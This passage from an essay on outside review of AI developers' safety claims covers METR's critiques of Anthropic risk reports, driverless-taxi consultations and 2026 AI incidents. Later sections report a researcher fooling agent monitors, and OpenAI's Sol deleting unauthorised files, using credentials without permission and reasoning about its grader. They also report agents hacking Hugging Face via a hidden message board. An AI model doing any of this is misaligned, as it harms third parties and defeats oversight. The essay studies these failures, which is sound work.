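Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its list. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended that readers start with the earlier review. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic made its corrections, which they couldn't have done if METR had published only a final review.

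### How a conclusion can stand when its argument fails

METR's harshest review, in May 2026, covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. This is the danger that a model could do scientific research by itself and so bring about dangerous advances very quickly. Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low because the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer use them to establish what the model was unable to do and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

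The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Eleven participants thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the last five and concluded that they had either used a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

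That was inaccurate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but that is not the same as answering no. METR learned of the missing answer only through private correspondence, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

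The survey would have been weak evidence even with all 16 answers. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have counted them as unanimous. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Its opening lines told employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then followed up only with the employees who had given alarming answers. Even if people misread the question equally often in both directions, this would correct only the mistakes that made the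 model look dangerous. METR had seen summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR had its own reasons to distrust such surveys. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The models have improved greatly since, but people may still be poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

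METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's published evidence was inadequate to show this. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

These two judgements are compatible because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader initially sees a 5% chance that the model can automate research. If it can't, the survey has a 95% chance of clearing it. If it can, the survey still has a 60% chance of clearing it, because the lowest option is so broad and the follow-ups go in one direction. A survey that clears the model then lowers the reader's estimate only from 5% to about 3.2%.

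Now suppose there is a 95% chance that months of public use would pass without a credible report of automation if the model lacks the ability, but only a 10% chance if it has it. After months without such a report, the reader's suspicion that the model has the ability falls to about 0.3%. Without the survey, it would have fallen to about 0.6%. The conclusion is well supported, mostly by the lack of reports from public use.

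This matters because Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. A reviewer looking back after three months can say that the release turned out to be low-risk, but that doesn't show that the company had good grounds for it at the time. This kind of evidence is also unavailable for a model that a developer uses only internally, since the public never tries it. METR's review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then.

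METR also objected that Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and that ruling this out does not rule out the danger Anthropic was worried about. Research could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. This objection became more important later in the year.

### Two reviews of the August report

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting on models that outsiders could not use. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, a concern METR had raised since the pilot.

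Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's October 20 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deeper access that the company had since promised to independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

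The section on automated research led to a more serious disagreement. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of the work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR read a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

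METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A model can cross this threshold while the risk is still low, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. The dispute matters because a company that is late to conclude that it has crossed a threshold may also be late to strengthen its safeguards.

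Readers of the public report could have suspected that Anthropic's estimate was too low, but they would have had little evidence for it. The relevant measurements came from inside the company, and some concerned models that outsiders could not test. In May, METR had made up for a weak survey with public evidence about a model that anyone could use, but the public had no such evidence about Model 2.

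### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a separate and much larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed employees. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

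METR's figure of 1.9 compares progress after October 2025 with progress before it, while Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of its research with the pace it would have without AI. If, for illustration, AI caused 60% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.36, so the additional help from AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.4. A comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025. METR's assessment also covers models that Anthropic finished training after July. The figure of 1.9 therefore does not by itself show that the August statement was false, and METR's criticism of that statement depends on its reading of the private report.

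Employees using the most capable internal model gave far higher estimates. In informal polls and interviews, they reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If the whole research process had sped up that much, the models should have been improving much faster than they were. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, as participants did in METR's 2025 trial, or other parts of the work slow them down.

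Anyone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can defend a lower estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public data could show a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the results for unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, a careful outsider could have reached the wrong conclusion only because Anthropic had not published the relevant data.

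METR's readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind its estimate. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about the risk, but redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its summary, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit it together. As a result, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

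The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence is ambiguous, and another team might weigh it differently. If it had pointed clearly in one direction, most competent reviewers would have reached the same conclusion, and it would matter less that only METR had seen it. METR's estimate could be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which parts of it depend on disputed judgements.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and risk providing "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was studying. He called this a trade-off and said the company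 was still weighing it.

The argument is a reasonable defence of withholding research methods. A list of techniques that had doubled Anthropic's pace would be valuable to every competitor, including some with weaker safeguards. The same argument could justify withholding the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which thezvi complained that Anthropic had redacted, because knowing where progress is likely to stall would help a rival decide where to spend money. But it is only a reason not to publish the evidence. Anthropic could show the same evidence to a second independent team, or to government testers, without giving competitors anything, and readers could then compare two judgements.

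Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Fast progress could attract investors, but evidence that the company was approaching a danger threshold could lead regulators to step in. McCandlish's reasons may be sincere, but an outsider cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

The published disagreement did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work. After reading their report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and still did not treat the threshold for automated research as crossed.

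thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that Anthropic could not be confident of this after METR's findings. The company has a possible answer. METR's estimate included a newer internal model, and even the early version of Mythos 5.2's underlying model that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The blogger considers the models close enough for the objection to stand. The evidence that would show how much the differences matter is mostly inside Anthropic.

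### Who chooses, pays and can silence the reviewer?

Anthropic invited METR to do the 11-week assessment, and McCandlish says the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board, could also have requested an external review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the trust had not done so when the report came out, and thought it should at least do so next time. In practice, Anthropic therefore decided who reviewed it and what they saw.

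METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. But AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have given it free access to their models, which it also uses for research and engineering, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A reviewer that charges no fees can still depend on a developer, because a developer that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewer back. METR would then lose access to the unpublished evidence that makes its reviews useful.

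Anthropic's power over publication has changed from one review to the next. For the pilot, Anthropic and METR informally agreed that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information. Anthropic had a general right of veto for the reviews of March and May 2026, and again on October 20. METR said in the spring that it wanted to limit Anthropic to making redactions. By November, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted far more of the evidence behind METR's larger assessment than it had in any earlier review.

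If a company used a veto to block harsh reviews and let mild ones through, a published endorsement would tell readers very little. Two facts make this less worrying in Anthropic's case. In the spring, METR was free to tell the public that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review hadn't appeared. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish the May review, in which METR called the company's evidence inadequate. But a veto can distort the public record even if nobody uses it. METR knew about the veto while it was writing, and outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer softened a criticism in advance.

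Disclosure rules can limit the damage from redactions. In November, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There, it told readers that the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

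Readers therefore know that the four-company report is missing little of importance, while the November assessment is missing a great deal. Without these statements, a heavily redacted review might look much like a lightly redacted one. Readers still can't check the evidence, but they know how much they have to take on trust. Anthropic's own risk reports could include the same kind of statement from an outsider, as the pilot and Opus 4.6 reports did when METR commented on their redactions.

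Some of the most informative access is to a developer's systems rather than its documents. A METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic and tested the software that monitors AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, since a model has to do much of its planning in writing. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans, which is why METR's question about training pressure in the pilot was important.

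In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. McCandlish said that METR's assessment was separate from this plan but showed why it was a good idea. Employee-level access would let evaluators find evidence that the company had not thought to give them, such as a failed experiment or an engineer's concerns, but it would not by itself give them the right to publish what they found.

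The 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further than these individual arrangements. Independent auditors would use deep, secure access to unpublished information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against common standards. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to detect even deliberate deception by the developer.

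METR's reviews have matched the proposal more closely on access than on verification. METR saw a great deal in November, but Anthropic had collected much of that data and scored it with its own index. To rule out deception, a reviewer would need to choose records at random, trace figures back to the original experiments and interview staff whom the company had not selected. METR attempted such interviews in the pilot and spoke to one person.

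With auditing, the public would still have to rely on experts, since the proposal accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret. Auditing could make that reliance safer by letting someone check the auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but in the United States a public oversight board inspects the auditors of listed companies and can read their working papers. No public body has a comparable right to inspect METR's files on Anthropic.

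## Who answers when the public is asked, and does it change the decision?

Anthropic invited METR to see its evidence, whereas anyone can submit a public comment, including people a developer would never invite. But "consultation" can mean three different procedures. A regulator may ask for comments on one system before permitting it, a government may ask for comments on rules that will apply to every system, or a company may survey people about how they want its models to behave. Only the first directly tests a developer's safety claim. Frontier models do not go through it, but driverless taxis do, and a case in California left a detailed record of what the objectors said and what happened next.

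### San Francisco's objections to driverless taxis

In late 2022, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and Google's sister company Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to let them expand their driverless taxi services. Cruise wanted to charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. It could already charge in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and offer free driverless rides throughout the city all day.

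The California Public Utilities Commission requires a company to file a passenger safety plan, which the public can read and comment on. The Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) describes Cruise's plan, which covered pick-ups, unplanned stops, driving near railway lines and help for passengers in an emergency. The rules for these plans did not require companies to explain what a car would do after hitting a pedestrian. Another agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), was responsible for deciding whether the cars could drive safely, and it had already approved Cruise's cars for the whole city.

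Cruise's application drew 39 letters of support and three critical responses. The supporters included disability groups, chambers of commerce and technology lobbyists, who wrote mostly about the benefits of driverless cars. The critics were San Francisco's transport and disability agencies, the Los Angeles transport department and an association of public transit operators. When the Commission published a draft approval in May 2023, it received 30 more comments, 27 supporting Cruise and two opposing it.

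San Francisco's objections were much more specific than the letters of support. Emergency callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in seven months, most of them by Cruise cars. One Cruise car had blocked a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and another had driven over a fire hose. The Commission replied to the city's main points in writing:

| San Francisco's objection | The Commission's reply |
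|---|---|
| The cars block traffic and get in the way of firefighters | This is concerning, but "anecdotes" are not a strong enough basis for changing the decision |
| Cruise's cars seem to have far more injury collisions per mile than human drivers | The city's analysis covers too few miles and ignores the type of road and who was responsible |
| Cruise should expand in steps, and not downtown or at peak hours | Earlier rules require no steps, and the DMV has approved the whole city |
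| Cruise has redacted the data that outsiders need | Cruise followed the confidentiality procedure, and the Commission will consider the matter separately |

The Commission was right that the city's collision figures were weak. Four injury collisions in 790,000 miles is about five per million miles, but with so few collisions the true rate could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13 per million. A safety driver was in the car in three of the four collisions, and someone else ran into the back of the car in three.

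But the shortage of data also weakened the case for Cruise. The Commission said it was encouraged that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its permit, none of which caused injuries. It considered the data too limited to count against the cars but still counted it in their favour. In a safety case, Cruise would have had the burden of proof.

Better figures might not have helped the city. An earlier Commission decision had set no minimum standard for driving performance, so Cruise only needed a complete and reasonable plan. Because San Francisco's protest reopened questions the Commission had already settled, the Commission's staff ruled that it was not a proper protest and treated it as an ordinary response.

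The city's persistence brought out some new information. At a public meeting on August 7, 2023, three days before the vote, the companies revealed how many cars they had on the road and how long they took to retrieve stranded ones. According to San Francisco (2023), the city had repeatedly asked for these figures without success. Cruise reported an average of 14 minutes across 177 retrievals. The city's fire chief replied that a fire can double in size in one minute. By then, her department had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, and the city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds.

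On August 10, the commissioners approved both companies' requests three to one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) reports. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog counted more than six hours of public comment before the vote, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2023). The Commission put no limit on Cruise's hours, area or fleet size, just as its staff had proposed in May. It promised to work on better data reporting and kept the power to suspend or revoke the permits. San Francisco asked for a stay and then for a rehearing.

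### The crash, and what Cruise left out

On October 2, less than eight weeks after the vote, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise later explained that the car had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The company's dealings with regulators over the next day damaged it more than the crash did. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the Commission. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise meant to show officials a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly,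 and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had dragged the woman. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the Cruise car hit her. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

The law firm criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators (Fortune, 2024) but found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024). That finding deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and its parent company, interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators, and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation,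 and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business the following month.

### Did the objectors see it coming?

San Francisco did not predict the October 2 accident, in which the car moved when it should have stayed where it was. The city's agencies had complained mostly about cars that stopped when they shouldn't have, and the Commission's detailed account of the objections contains nothing about what a car might do after a collision.

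The city was right in its more general argument that Cruise's cars behaved badly in unusual situations, that the public data were too poor to show how often, and that the company should therefore expand slowly. In safety-case terms, this argument was a defeater that challenged the evidence. A critic can be right that a company knows too little about how its car behaves in an emergency without knowing which emergency will go wrong.

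It's less clear that the city's proposals would have prevented the crash. San Francisco wanted to keep the expanded service out of downtown, and the accident happened downtown, at Fifth and Market Streets. But Cruise already had permission to offer free rides there, which the August vote did not affect. Refusing the application might have slowed the fleet's growth, but it would not have taken the cars off the street.

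The comment process therefore gave the public useful information and a written reply, but did not change the permit. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road by using its power to suspend a permit immediately when it lost confidence in the company.

### A federal decision on Zoox

In a more recent case, those who wanted conditions got a different result. Zoox, owned by Amazon, makes a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It could not sell rides in the taxi unless the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempted the vehicle from eight federal safety standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers.

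In September, NHTSA (2025) said it would ask for comments on Zoox's application only once it had enough information to judge it. The agency sent Zoox questions, which the company answered in January, and then published the answers and other documents, some of them redacted. *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), the Federal Register notice inviting comments, gave the public until April 10. Commenters could therefore respond to the company's answers as well as its application, which San Francisco could not do for most of its dispute with Cruise.

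The agency received few comments, probably no more than about 120, since the final decision is item 134 in the public file. Zoox's supporters included the American Council of the Blind, which had also backed Cruise; the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank; and the Consumer Technology Association, whose members include companies that build automated vehicles. TTD (2026), an alliance of transport unions, warned the agency that approval would set a bad precedent. Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026) dismisses the unions' safety concerns as cover for a fear of losing jobs. The unions do have an interest in the outcome, as do Zoox's supporters, but that doesn't make their concerns wrong.

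At the end of July, NHTSA granted the exemption for two years and up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The agency accepted that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met all the standards. But Zoox also needs separate "Operational Authorizations", which the agency can widen as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). This is close to the step-by-step approval that San Francisco had asked for in 2023.

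Zoox's supporters got what they wanted, but their comments may not have persuaded anyone, because the Transportation Department already had a policy of speeding up the commercial use of driverless cars. Finding out whether the comments made a difference would require knowing what the agency had planned to do before it read them.

The public may not get many more chances to comment on individual vehicles. NHTSA is rewriting its standards and says exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished. Carmakers would then certify their own vehicles, and critics could comment only on the general rules. In July, the agency changed one of those rules before taking public comments. The change lets vehicles qualify for an exemption even if they were built before it was granted, and the agency took comments on it until August 31, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing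 an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

### Comment on rules for AI

Governments have consulted the public on AI rules several times, with far more participants than in the Zoox case. A 2024 consultation on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models drew about 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations then joined the drafting process, in which independent experts wrote three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. Participants could comment on each draft.

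The first draft of the code listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The third draft required developers to assess only four in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider. Civil-society groups protested, and the final code requires developers to consider a wider range of risks, including those to fundamental rights, when they decide what else to assess.

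Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. Developers had their own workshops, while other participants mostly submitted questions during large online meetings. Drafters had reason to meet developers separately, since only developers could say whether a measure was workable and only they would have to sign the code. But developers could also use those meetings to resist measures that were workable but expensive. The narrower list of risks suited developers, but some AI safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on the most severe dangers, so the list's adoption does not prove that the companies prevailed.

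The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, held a smaller and more technical consultation on how developers should prevent misuse of their models. It published a first draft in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts and organisations, and published a second draft in January 2025. The second draft added advice on evaluations and on cyber and biological risks. It also gave more weight to marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, as supporters of openly released models had urged. The commenters helped improve the guidance, but it was voluntary and developers could ignore it.

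In February 2025, the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI urged the government to override state AI laws and protect the use of copyrighted material for training. The plan, published in July, did neither, although it told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. In December, the administration went further against state laws with an executive order, which does not require public comment.

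These consultations also differ in whether the government must consider the responses. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it must consider the comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. A request for ideas, such as the one for the Action Plan, creates no such duty. A detailed objection from a small group can therefore have more legal force in rule-making than thousands of letters answering a request for ideas.

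### Whose comments prevail?

Research on US rule-making offers better evidence than any single consultation. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared the proposed and final versions of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and examined almost 1,700 comments on them. They checked whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the agency moved in that direction. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters.

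The study mostly covered rules that attracted little public attention, with an average of about 50 comments each. It also can't fully separate influence from agreement, because businesses may have sent better information or asked for changes that an agency already had in mind. And an agency that expects opposition from an industry may weaken a rule before proposing it, so comparing the proposed and final rules would miss that influence.

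In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency proposed a rule, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups. By the time the public could comment, the agency and the companies had often been discussing the rule for years.

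An older study, Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), found less of a bias. It covered 11 rules from three agencies, one of them NHTSA. Businesses wrote a large share of the comments, but Golden found no consistent sign that they got their way. Agencies rarely made big changes, and they tended to listen to commenters who supported the proposal. This fits the two driverless-taxi decisions, in which regulators sided with the supporters on the main question.

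For AI safety, these findings suggest that opening a decision to everyone will not by itself balance the companies' influence. Developers have the most at stake, the most staff and most of the data. San Francisco was an unusually strong opponent, with its own lawyers, engineers and fire department, yet it could not get Cruise's unredacted records.

### Surveys of what people want from a model

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on an experiment published in October 2023. About 1,000 American adults used an online platform to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained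 a model on it.

About half of the public's principles overlapped in substance with those Anthropic had written. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. Anthropic did not adopt the whole list for its products, but it used one principle, on respect for disability rights, in training Claude 3, released in March 2024.

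OpenAI's exercise, published in August 2025, concerned its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank answers to contentious questions and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied, and staff considered changing the text where the two differed. They adopted some changes, mostly clarifications, and rejected others. For example, they decided against allowing political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass manipulation.

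In both cases public input had a traceable effect on a company's text, whereas in San Francisco it had no such traceable effect. But the companies chose the participants, the questions and the answers they would act on. The participants also gave their preferences, which nobody could call mistaken. A preference for an impartial chatbot has no bearing on whether the chatbot can help to make a weapon, or whether a monitor would catch it sabotaging research. Participants did not see a safety case, so they could not dispute one.

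### No comment period for a safety case

No frontier developer is known to have opened a public comment period on a safety case before a release or a training run. The closest equivalents are private reviews before release and published reviews afterwards, such as the reviews of DeepMind's and Anthropic's arguments.

Speed is the most obvious obstacle. The Commission took almost eight months to decide on Cruise's application, and NHTSA took ten months from its first notice on Zoox. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor in September, so either procedure would have lasted longer than the gap between the two releases. A shorter procedure is possible, since California's normal period for protests is 20 days and a developer could publish a draft argument while still running its final tests. A company may also want to keep an upcoming release secret from competitors, but a draft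 could describe the argument and the planned tests without revealing the model's scores.

A developer would also have to decide which objections could delay the release. In the Cruise case, people could comment on driving performance for months, but the rules set no level of performance that would have led to a refusal. A comment period on a frontier model would have the same weakness if the developer had not said which findings would change its decision.

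### Criticism that nobody asked for

Outsiders publish their objections in newsletters, on forums and on social media after a document appears. thezvi went through the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report claim by claim. He agreed that the risk from current models was low and praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld, but he rejected two of the main claims.

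He rejected the claim that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from a severe and widespread misalignment that it did not know about, pointing out that a company is unlikely to have protected itself against a flaw it failed to detect. He also rejected the claim that Anthropic had considered enough ways for a model to cause a catastrophe. The company had listed eight and argued that each was unlikely. He compared this to testing a student on questions seen in advance, because the company had prepared for exactly those eight and a real failure might happen some other way. The list also leaves out harm that a model causes through carelessness while pursuing another aim.

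These objections require no inside knowledge, because they concern whether the conclusions follow. But he wrote that an outsider could hardly judge several of the claims about hidden misalignment. He also questioned Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would detect a serious problem, because the company had overlooked models breaking into real websites during its own tests until a retrospective review. Anthropic is not known to have replied to these criticisms.

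Developers sometimes respond to readers, as Anthropic did when it reworded its ambiguous threshold for automated research. Earlier, in March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a page about its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to make this clear.

Both corrections were easy for Anthropic to make. They changed the wording of a promise or restored a reference to one, and neither required Anthropic to raise a risk estimate or hold back a model. This kind of criticism works best when everyone can see the fault and the company can fix it quickly. A company can much more easily ignore an objection to a complicated argument, especially when the critic can't see the evidence and most customers will never read the exchange.

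Some people in AI safety want to organise this work by having critics keep a shared, ranked list of improvements to system cards, check each argument for gaps, and send sections on particular tests to the tests' designers. Critics would also press developers that rely on private evidence to show it to a trusted third party. An organised group could also track which objections a company had answered, something no single newsletter does.

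More criticism could, however, discourage openness. Anthropic's 186-page report gives critics far more to attack than a system card that doesn't mention safety testing, so the most open company may get the worst press. If that happens often enough, its managers may decide that a shorter report would be safer. Critics can reduce the incentive to disclose less by asking, each time a developer admits to a mistake, whether its competitors have said anything about making the same one.

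## Did the published documents warn of the failures of 2026?

Besides looking for gaps in a developer's reasoning, critics can check whether its documents prepared a careful reader for what later went wrong. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations, and Anthropic disclosed that a safeguard had been off in one of its systems for eleven months. OpenAI's system card described the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in but called it rare. Anthropic's failures were mostly outside the scope of its risk report.

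| Incident | Published beforehand | What happened | When the company knew | When the public learned | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 system card, July 9: the model oversteps more often than its predecessor, at low rates | Agents under test broke into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | A team saw early signs in late May; OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
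| Anthropic models and three organisations | February risk report on a few catastrophic risks; system cards on the models' abilities | Models under test entered real systems, from April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's safeguard gap | February risk report, which left the affected system out | A filter for weapons requests did not run, May 2025 to April 2026 | By August; the gap ended in April | August 14 | Anthropic |

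The table leaves out the case of an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian Medicare portal. Without firm dates for the event and for OpenAI's discovery of it, there is no way to tell which documents should have warned of it.

### A risk that OpenAI named and called rare

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warned that Sol, the most capable of the three models it covers, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked. In one case inside the company, Sol could not find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it wiped files on three others. In another, it searched for stored credentials and used them without permission. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible. OpenAI also found that Sol often reasoned about how it would be graded, especially on impossible coding tasks.

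These habits, which the system card had described, reappeared in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on the ExploitGym hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as one they had solved. The agents also rarely gave up, used credentials found on the internet, and kept trying to work out how the automated scorer would judge them.

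The card's assurance that "absolute rates remain low" was less useful. To estimate the rates, OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions, had Sol write the next turn, and used a monitor to grade the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had never seen Sol reach it.

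Such a rate can be accurate and still leave readers unprepared, because OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. At a hypothetical rate of one agent in 10,000 trying to break out, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 agents will try.

The agents also influenced one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used a hidden message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted more than 70,000 messages and files. A rate measured on ordinary coding sessions poorly predicts what hundreds of agents will do once they share their discoveries.

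### A model outside the card's scope

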